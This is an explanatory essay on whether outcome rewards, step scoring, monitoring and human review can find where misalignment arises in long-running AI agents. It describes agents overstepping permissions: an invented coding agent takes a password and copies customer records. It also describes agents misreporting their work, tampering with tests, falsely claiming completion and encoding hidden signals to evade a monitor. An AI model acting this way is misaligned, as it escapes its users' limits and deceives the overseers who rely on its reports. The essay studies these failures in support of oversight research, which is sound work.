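# Whether conventional supervision can find misalignment in autonomous AI agents

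## What supervision means for an agent, and what the claim says

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through many actions, such as running code or using websites, and sees the result of each action before it takes the next. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent receives a goal and works out how to reach it. *AI Alignment*, an explainer from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes agents in roughly this way. Supervising an AI model usually means that a person rates an answer, a program checks a result, or a user approves an action. These methods suit short exchanges better. Critics claim that these methods miss misalignment (roughly, behaviour that users and developers did not intend) in agents, or cannot show where it began, and that the problem grows as agents become more autonomous.

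In an invented but ordinary case, a programmer asks a coding agent to work overnight repairing a payment program whose tests fail. She gives it the program's files and a test computer, and tells it to stay out of the customer database. The agent opens files, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Each action, together with the reasoning that led to it, is a step. The full record of the run, with instructions, reasoning, actions and results in order, is a trajectory. This one has 600 steps. At step 412, the agent found that the last failing test needed realistic customer data, so it took a colleague's password from an old settings file and copied a few records out of the database. In the morning, the programmer finds a short message in which the agent reports that all tests pass but doesn't mention the password or the copied records.

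An agent's run can unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The best-known related measurement is the "50% time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this number measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. METR updated its estimates in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relying on an account in The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

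That figure comes from well-defined tasks with checkable answers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that on real internal work, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on the time horizon. It is less reassuring about supervision, because an agent that will fail at a long task can still act for hours and leave hours of records.

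### Two senses of supervision

During training, supervision means giving the model a signal. Developers score its output, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Once the model is in use, supervision means oversight, which Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, define as the work of supervising agents so that people can recognise and address their failures. Oversight is meant to catch or prevent particular actions without changing the model. Passi and Singh, who studied coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, divide it into audits after the run, monitoring during the run, and steering, which means setting the task, constraints and permissions beforehand.

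The two are easy to confuse because one can provide data for the other. Companies can train agents on the ratings users give while working with them, including ratings from users who have stopped paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that user preferences are a poor proxy for the quality of oversight. If inattentive users keep approving what agents do, training on their approval would favour agents that are pleasant to work with even when poorly supervised. The paper offers this as a prediction, by analogy with sycophancy, the learned habit of telling users what they want to hear. It proposes checking approval against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agents.

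Conventional supervision, as the claim uses the idea, consists of five practices. They differ in how much of a trajectory reaches the supervisor.

| Practice | When it happens | What it observes | What it would yield in the overnight case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings of answers | Training | The answer, as a person reads it | A clear report of success |
| Rewards for final results | Training | Whether the end state passes a check | A pass |
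| Fixed tests before release | Between training and use | Behaviour on tasks that developers chose in advance | Nothing about this run, only about runs thought to resemble it |
| Approval of single actions | During the run | One proposed action at a time | A request to open a settings file, at two in the morning |
| Human reading of records | During or after the run | As much of the trajectory as the reader has time for | Step 412, if she gets that far |

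Only the last practice gives anyone access to the whole trajectory, and it is also the one that costs the most human time.

### What counts as misalignment

Companies use the word "misalignment" broadly. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of its own models' behaviour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* defines it more simply as actions that humans did not intend. Both definitions are too broad to test the claim, since an agent that tries to repair the payment program and breaks it has also done something nobody intended.

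A narrower definition counts behaviour that departs from what the user or developer intended as misalignment only if the agent was able to comply. The overnight agent met this condition because it could have stopped at step 411 and reported one failing test. If an agent wiped a table because it got the syntax of a command wrong, that mistake would not count, because it came from a lack of ability. The definition does not require a motive, a plan or a wish to deceive.

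The condition about ability is hard to apply in long runs. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. An agent that has forgotten an instruction cannot follow it, so under the narrow definition this was incompetence, yet OpenAI lists the fix under improved alignment. An outsider sees the same broken rule whether the agent forgot it or disregarded it. To help tell which happened, a supervisor can check whether the agent's reasoning mentions the rule shortly before the agent breaks it, or rerun the task with the rule restated near the end.

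Misalignment is different from a failure caused by ambiguous instructions. Suppose the programmer had said only "get the tests to pass", and the test computer had a working connection to the database. The agent would then have had little reason to think the data was off limits, and the departure from her intention would be mostly her doing. Using a colleague's password is harder to excuse as the result of an ambiguous instruction. Misuse is also different from misalignment, because a person supplies the harmful goal, either by telling the agent to steal the records or by hiding that order in a web page the agent will read.

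The definition is hardest to apply when an agent exceeds its permissions to finish the task it was given. The agent may have no goal of its own, and the user may be delighted with the result, but the user intended the permissions as well as the task. Permissions matter only when they stop an agent from doing something it otherwise would. Passi and Singh recount a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This counts as misalignment on the narrow definition because the system had another way to respect the limit.

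IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a milder and more awkward case, one of OpenAI's own six. A user asked an unreleased model for the names and ID numbers of lakes above a certain size, and the agent worked out the correct answer with a short program. The instructions also asked for a browser citation, so the agent uploaded a file to the internet to cite, without asking the user. This satisfied the letter of the instruction. But a citation should let a reader check a claim against something other than the claimant, and a file the agent uploaded itself doesn't allow that. The agent could have said that it had computed the answer. Its behaviour counts as misalignment, if a small one, although a better instruction would have prevented it. Calling it misaligned doesn't settle what caused it, and the rival view below takes up that dispute.

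### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether supervision can "capture where misalignment emerges" may be asking any of these:

- Did misalignment occur in this run?
- At which step did it begin?
- At which point in training did the model learn the tendency?

Localisation means answering either of the last two questions. In the overnight case, a log of database connections would show that something happened. Which step to blame is more debatable. The agent used the password at step 412, but it may have opened the settings file at step 398, and at step 371 it may have started to reason as if it had to pass the last test by any means. Nothing in the 600 steps can establish what in training caused the behaviour. The tendency might come from thousands of practice runs that rewarded the agent for passing the tests, regardless of how it did so.

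Finding the harmful steps in an agent's trajectory does not always identify the source of its misalignment. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports a result called "phantom transfer" that shows this. Researchers further trained a model on synthetic agent trajectories that included harmful actions, and its misaligned behaviour increased. The increase still occurred when they deleted every harmful action from the trajectories before training. A developer could therefore find and remove every bad step in the training data and still end up with a misaligned model. This is one finding on artificial data, and it may not carry over to ordinary training.

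Measuring the answer to the first question takes two numbers. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads an agent's record and flags suspected misalignment. Its quality depends on both of these:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{misaligned cases flagged}}{\text{all misaligned cases}}\qquad\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}}$$

Neither recall nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags every run has perfect recall. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare misalignment is. Suppose 20 runs in 10,000 are misaligned, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It flags 18 of the 20 misaligned runs and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so about one flagged run in twelve is misaligned.

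A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per run. If a monitor judges each step separately with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and the errors are independent, it will raise at least one alarm in $1-0.999^{600}$, or about 45%, of harmless 600-step runs. Recall is hard to measure in ordinary use because its denominator includes the cases everybody missed, and nobody knows how many there are. Researchers therefore estimate recall on runs where they already know what went wrong or arranged it themselves.

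### The four premises

The claim that conventional supervision fails for autonomous agents rests on four premises:

1. Rewards for results do not show which step was wrong.
2. Behaviour trained and tested on short tasks does not predict behaviour on long ones.
3. Checks on single actions miss what a sequence of actions does.
4. People cannot read enough of the record.

Any of these claims could be false while the others hold, and they support different conclusions. Supervision fails to locate the problem when a reward cannot pick out the bad step, but it fails to detect any problem when a check passes every action in a harmful sequence.

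The premise about rewards is close to true by definition. If a reward depends only on the end state, two trajectories with the same end state earn the same reward. The agent that stole a password and an agent that wrote its own artificial test data both receive a passing grade. How much this matters in practice is an open question, because training compares very many runs and the comparison might reveal some information about the steps. Supervision is harder still when no program can check the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research tasks whose answers are hard to verify and points out that human approval of such work does not show that it is correct. Developers can then try to improve the signal, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can judge, or they can train on easier tasks and hope that good behaviour carries over.

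The premise about short tasks contradicts that hope. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington policy institute, says that some behaviours appear only over time, and that short tests may miss what a model does with long-horizon goals, conflicting instructions or tools. In 2026, OpenAI found failures in a long-running model that its existing tests had not captured. It is less clear that length is the cause. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures arise only once a model meets the full range of real use, which would apply to a chatbot as well. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the author expects his own way of using AI models to make misalignment more common and more visible, but he runs agents for long periods on tasks that are also very difficult and hard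 to check. Any of these three features could be the cause, so the premise needs evidence that separates their effects.

The overnight case is a fair illustration of the premise about single actions, since coding agents routinely open settings files, connect to databases, copy rows and run tests. OpenAI now holds that monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track what an agent is aiming at over a whole trajectory. Chetan Arora of Monash University, speaking to The Indian Express, listed behaviour that current monitoring tends to miss, including slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and the use of a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. He would treat it as a warning sign if an agent was refused access and then tried another way in, a pattern that takes at least two steps to see. But a plain rule against connecting to the customer database would have stopped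 the overnight agent at a single action. The premise applies only to failures in which no individual action breaks a rule that someone could have written beforehand, and how common those failures are is an empirical question.

The premise about reading rests partly on arithmetic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report on OpenAI's internal figures, says that each researcher uses 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per day, up from 0.5, which is more than 45 hours of agent activity. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes that a person can supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so oversight becomes a question of where to direct attention.

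One version of this premise does not depend on the volume of the record. Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about oversight in general. On this version, people could read the record, at least for one agent, but doing so would remove the reason for having the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that putting a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change. Having another AI model read the record might get round the shortage of human time, but it is not conventional supervision and would not refute the premise.

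### The rival view

The opposing position is that most agent failures come from bad configuration and unclear instructions, which ordinary practice can fix. On this view, the programmer's real error was leaving a password in a settings file the agent could read. Removing the password, restricting the agent's network access, and telling it what to do when a test needs data it doesn't have would solve the problem without any new science of oversight.

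Several sources partly support this rival view. *Gone Rogue?*, from the consultancy Forrester, looks at tests in which models refused shutdown, sabotaged code and lied to testers, and calls the behaviour a predictable result of flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions. Only the point about ambiguous instructions supports the rival view, since a user cannot fix a training incentive by writing a better prompt. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) goes further towards the rival view by treating misalignment among cooperating agents as a failure of inference. Each agent must infer from evidence what its role requires, and when it gets this wrong, it falls back on a generic goal. Supplying role-specific evidence made the agents more reliable, often by more than extra computation at run time did. However, the study used additional specialised models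 to supply that evidence, which involves much more than clarifying instructions.

Arora's remarks to The Indian Express suggest that the two positions are less opposed than they look. He says organisations deploy agents without specifying what they may do, which leaves their monitoring with only a vague, unwritten idea of good behaviour to check against. If he is right, unclear boundaries cause some failures and make the others harder to detect. Someone still has to notice when a badly configured agent is doing harm.

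The two views differ on what should happen when instructions are clear. If the rival view is right, failures should then become rare. One of OpenAI's six cases is evidence against that view, because agents working together put files on a public file-hosting site although, as ITPro reports, the task required them to use only local files. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, is also hard to blame on a badly worded request. But "most failures" is a statement about proportions, and OpenAI cautions that its six reports describe individual instances and do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. Settling the question would require counting failures by cause over a known number of runs.

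## Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Outcome supervision trains an agent using a score that depends only on the final result, so a cheating run and an honest one get the same score if they end in the same state. Comparing many runs may make up for this, depending on how training uses the scores.

### How one score reaches every step

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts at a task. Write $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability that a model with internal settings $\theta$ takes action $a_t$ at step $t$, where $s_t$ is everything it has seen so far. The standard method, policy gradient, changes the settings in this direction:

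$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the reward the model can expect, $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in settings that would make action $a_t$ more likely. $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than usual. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Choosing $A_t$ for each step is called credit assignment. When developers score only the result, the simplest choice is to give all $T$ steps the same advantage.

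Developers often compute that shared advantage by comparing a group of the agent's runs on the same task. The training procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose an agent attempts a coding task four times. In one run it edits the tests so they pass, and scores 1. In the other three it works honestly, fails to fix the bug, and scores 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

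| Run | Reward | Advantage of every step in the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampers with the tests | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| Each of the three honest runs | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

The harmless steps in the tampering run, such as reading an error message, get the same +1.73 as the tampering itself. In an honest run, a good diagnosis gets −0.58, and so does the final message admitting that the test still fails.

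Comparing runs can still identify the decisive step statistically. Suppose all four runs begin by opening the same program file. That action gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to about zero, so the update leaves it roughly unchanged. Over many groups, the harmless quirks of winning runs tend to average out too. This leaves the step that made the difference between winning and losing, which in this example is the tampering. Training on results then makes that step more likely, and the habit may also spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

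The premise about rewards therefore has two problems. The first is noise, because a single score gives little information about any particular step, but more runs reduce it. The second is that the score favours the wrong behaviour, and more runs only make that bias clearer. An honest success in the group wouldn't fix this. If one honest run had also passed, every step in both passing runs would get an advantage of +1. If all four runs had passed, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

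According to *The Horizon Gap*, outcome-only rewards grow sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen, which is why credit assignment and step-level supervision have become the central technical problem in training long-running agents. In the 600-step overnight run, a single pass or fail would be the only feedback on 600 decisions.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Process supervision gives each step its own training signal. People can score steps directly, but this is slow and expensive, so developers usually train a "process reward model" on human judgements and use it to score the rest.

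The early evidence comes from school mathematics and from models that are now long out of date. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Supervising results and supervising steps gave similar final-answer errors, 23.5% and 22.3% in the basic comparison, but the reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, the lowest rate of wrong steps was 12.4% when the model trained directly on final answers, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. These estimates are noisy, and the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to see the error, or 22.8% if only one did.

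One result from Uesato and colleagues counts against the premise. They also trained a reward model purely on whether final answers were right, and its scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. When they trained the solver against this reward model, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell to 5.5%. So training on results can teach a model to judge steps. They warned that the effect might be specific to their data, which is plausible. A model that learns to predict wrong answers in arithmetic also learns to spot wrong steps, because those steps usually lead to wrong answers, whereas an agent that tampers with its tests takes a wrong step that reliably leads to a pass.

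*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to harder competition problems, with far more human labour. OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used labels only up to the first mistake in each solution, so both kinds of supervision provide the same information about a correct solution, but only process supervision shows where the error is in an incorrect one.

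Their step-scoring model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. Take a five-step solution with a bad fourth step:

$$0.99\times0.98\times0.97\times0.10\times0.95\approx0.09$$

The product is low because one step scored 0.10, so a reviewer can see that something is wrong and where. Averaging the same five scores would give about 0.80, which looks respectable. But multiplying penalizes long runs. If an agent takes 600 steps and each has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the product is about 0.002, even if nothing is wrong with the run.

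Lightman and colleagues used the score to pick the best of many candidate solutions, which solved 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen, picking with the step-scoring model solved 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two scoring models had learned from different solutions, so they also ran a smaller comparison in which only the supervision differed, and the step-scoring model again did better. But they deliberately did not train the solver against the scores. Training would test a scorer more severely than picking from finished solutions does, because it would let the solver learn the scorer's weaknesses.

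### Why mathematics was the easy case

Lightman and colleagues' labellers saw one problem whose solution went from 5x = 2(3x − 7) to 5x = 6x − 14. Anyone who knows algebra can check that step, and nothing later in the solution can change whether it is correct. An agent's steps can rarely be judged on their own like this. For example, opening a settings file is routine if the agent needs the address of a test server, but it is the start of a theft if the agent is looking for a colleague's password.

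*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same contrast, noting that the correctness of an agent's individual action isn't clear-cut and that researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that research on step-scoring models remains concentrated on formal reasoning. When a system only looks things up, someone must still judge whether the retrieved passages support each step, as well as whether the logic holds. Even in mathematics, existing step-scoring models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than the standard sets, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025).

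The usual way to estimate a step's value from outcomes is to stop the agent after that step, let it finish the task several times, and count how often it succeeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, builds this idea into its definition of a step reward:

$$r_k=P(\text{correct final answer}\mid q,s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

Here $q$ is the task and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the steps so far. The formula measures whether success has become likely, whereas Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged whether each step was right. The two mostly agree for a sound algebraic step. But by the end of step 412 of the overnight run, the agent had copied the customer records and its chance of passing the last test had gone up, so a reward defined this way would reinforce the theft specifically.

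It would also take a lot of compute, since running eight continuations from each of 600 steps means 4,800 partial runs to score a single trajectory. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls such estimates unreliable for agents even on relatively simple tasks, and infeasible on long, complex ones.

Much of the work of 2026 therefore looks for cheaper step rewards. *The Horizon Gap* observes that nearly all these methods try to get step-level signals without human labels for each step. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's own attention, the weights that govern how strongly it draws on each part of the earlier text, to estimate which steps mattered to the final response. It then rewards or penalises those steps depending on how the final result compares with a running average. On ScienceWorld, a text-based test of simple science tasks, this improved performance at every checkpoint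 and cut the agent's interactions with the environment by 29.9%. The gains depended on how the method distributed the rewards, not simply on adding more of them.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) builds on RLAnything (2026), in which adding step scores to the final reward consistently beat outcome-only training for agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games or write code. OpenClaw-RL scores each action by what happened immediately afterwards, and adds the average step score to the score for the final result. This is closer to a real judgement of the step. But if both scores run from 0 to 1, a step scored 0 in a run that passes gets the same total as a step scored 1 in a run that fails.

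These improvements in task success and efficiency show that step rewards reduce noise, which is the less worrying half of the premise. They are weak evidence about misalignment because a method such as AttnSR, judging by its design, would give extra credit to whichever steps a successful cheat relied on.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on scores from a learned step-scoring model can learn to exploit the scorer's systematic flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* addresses this by replacing the learned judge with programmed checks on each step, which a model cannot pass just by sounding convincing. In the overnight case, one such check would be a ban on connecting to the customer database. Programmed checks work well for rules that someone thought to write down.

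### Approval in place of results

Even if the step scores were reasonably good, an agent could still learn to cheat if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, and proposed a remedy. They address multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

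Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises the reward now plus everything expected later:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that are further away. The sum is what makes it worthwhile to set up a cheat early and collect later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", deletes the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

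$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The term $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance. If a plan works for reasons the overseer can't see, its success doesn't reinforce the steps that led to it.

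The researchers tested this in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards so that only the treatment of later rewards differed. In the first, a language model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. It earned a high measured reward but performed poorly on a hidden set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA wrote better code, although its measured reward was lower.

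In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The ordinary agent soon avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without that information, and changing the nationality on the form didn't affect its decisions.

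The hidden signalling in the loan experiment was real and useful to the agent, but the monitor's pressure may not have caused it. In one run, the researchers mistakenly flipped the sign of the penalty, so the monitor rewarded open references to nationality, yet the ordinary agent still hid them. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

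In the third setting, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and score twice, but training with MONA did not.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced these cheats even though the agent received step-level rewards. Farquhar and colleagues argue that combining step rewards with ordinary training pushes an agent towards a process that both looks good and achieves a high final reward, which leaves room for any cheat the scorer can't see. They also found that MONA fails if the approval depends on the actual outcomes of the agent's actions. When they computed approval in the loan task by letting a fixed copy of a model finish the job and checking its score, the agent learned to pass nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. This rules out using many of the outcome-based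 step rewards that researchers are now developing as MONA's approval.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies whose value its overseer cannot see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. For this reason, in January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited. The incidents of 2026 make that argument less convincing. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected test outputs instead of computing them. In the overnight case, it would stop the final pass from rewarding the agent for opening the settings file at step 398, but it would not help with step 412 if an overseer read "obtained realistic data for the last test" and approved.

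The experiments are also small. The language models took two steps per task, and only the toy grid involved longer sequences. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up on the grid task, reports cheating in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and none under MONA, but those figures come from the original team's released data. Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most a few thousand steps, while the original used about a million, and an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. It is still unclear whether a realistic overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

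### When the judge is the weak point

Training on approval works only as well as the person or model giving the approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model on an imperfect imitation of human approval affects human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to turn ratings of answers into a training signal. They trained two small models (seven billion parameters each) on questions about long passages and on programming problems. 35 paid readers and 10 computing students judged answers the models gave before and after training, with three minutes per reading question and ten per program.

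Correctness barely improved, but approval rose, and the judges became much worse at rejecting wrong answers:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward learned from judgements of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward learned from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
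| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Nobody told the models to mislead anyone. On the reading task, the trained model got better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping a false argument consistent. On the programming task, it wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students resorted to writing a few simple tests, which the faulty code passed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they missed the faults.

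A control experiment supports the view that the reward was at fault. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models did improve, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The result is still limited because the models were small even for 2024, the time limits were tight, and the programming reward was a stand-in for human approval, although it agreed with the students' verdicts almost as often as the students agreed with each other.

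*Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites newer figures on related behaviour in much stronger models, taken from the developers' own documentation. On coding tasks that cannot be solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures measure how often a model tries to pass off bad work, whereas Wen and colleagues measured how often a reviewer would believe it.

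### Supervising work that is too hard to judge

If people can't reliably judge an answer, developers can try to make it easier to judge. Several proposals for doing this are called scalable oversight, and the simplest is task decomposition. A developer splits the question of whether the agent's night of work on the payment program is sound into smaller ones, such as whether each changed function matches its description and whether the agent used any credentials it wasn't given. People answer the smaller questions, and their answers are combined into a verdict on the whole.

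Recursive reward modelling adds trained assistants to help people judge a model's work. Developers first train a model on a task that people can judge unaided, such as finding bugs in a short function. People then use that model to help them judge a harder task, and their judgements train the next model, which helps them judge a still harder one. Each round depends on the previous assistant, so an undetected flaw in an early one can pass to all the later models.

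In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. Each debater therefore has a reason to point out the other's weakest claim. If one argues that the overnight agent stayed within its permissions, the other can point to step 412, so the programmer can check one step instead of reading 600. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent can attack it at any point. Wen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since training for persuasion can produce arguments that are consistent but wrong. However, their raters had no opposing model to expose the errors.

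*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that any of these methods is enough for the particularly hard task of judging whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Geoffrey Irving, one of its four authors, also led the 2018 paper that proposed debate, so he has a stake in that method. The paper's first objection is that splitting up a vague question often produces smaller vague questions. Someone still has to decide, for example, how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The authors grant that splitting up a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

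Their second objection is about recombining the parts. They imagine an agent writing ten research papers that each offer evidence that its successor has no hidden goals. The papers are very reassuring if treated as independent, but all ten may be wrong if they rest on the same mistaken assumption about how AI models work, however careful each one is.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Start from even odds that the successor has hidden goals, and suppose each paper is twice as likely to be reassuring if it has none. Ten independent reassuring papers bring the probability of hidden goals down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in that case the papers would look equally reassuring either way. The probability becomes

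$$\frac{0.9\times2^{-10}+0.1}{1+0.9\times2^{-10}+0.1}\approx0.09$$

That is about 9%, roughly ninety times higher, and most of it comes from the one assumption. The authors expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research because copies of a model share their training and its blind spots. They also expect the remaining errors to be the ones human reviewers miss, since training on approval removes the errors reviewers catch. They argue that existing debate and decomposition methods can't handle such correlations satisfactorily.

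There are partial replies, some of which the paper raises. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems face the same difficulty, and one proposal from their field is to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that attach probabilities to each link. That helps with dependencies someone has noticed, but the dangerous ones may be those nobody has noticed. Another option is to rely on a few key papers, which leaves fewer correlations to work out but requires trusting whoever chose them. For future work, the paper proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, then testing whether a separate agent can predict the original findings from them.

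The objection also matters less for finding violations than for showing that an agent is safe, which requires adding up many reassuring findings. One confirmed violation is enough to establish that the overnight run went wrong, even if the checkers are correlated. But correlated checkers can all make the same mistake and miss violations. Ten copies of the same model, each reading 60 of the 600 steps, might all regard a password in a settings file as fair to use, and their ten clean reports would then be worth little more than one.

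## Whether training and tests on short tasks predict behaviour on long ones

Good behaviour on short tasks carries over to long ones only unevenly, and the length of the task is often not the reason.

### Habits that spread from training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments. Emergent misalignment is the spread of a narrow bad habit to largely unrelated situations. Nobody has to teach reward hacking on purpose, because credit assignment reinforces cheating wherever a reward for results has a loophole. If the habit spread in the overnight agent, practice runs that rewarded tampering with tests would also have made it more likely to take a colleague's password.

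Other groups have followed up this work, with mixed results. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, a study by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable, in the hope that it learns to hack without learning to disobey. The prompt that asked for hacking produced the highest average misalignment rate of the prompts tested. A commenter on the post thought this conflicted with Anthropic's results, but added that misalignment was low on every test except one and that the error bars were fairly wide, so the conflict may be noise.

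*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on a version of its older model o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. That version had rarely succeeded at reward hacking in training, so it had little of the habit to spread to other behaviour, which weakens the result as counter-evidence.

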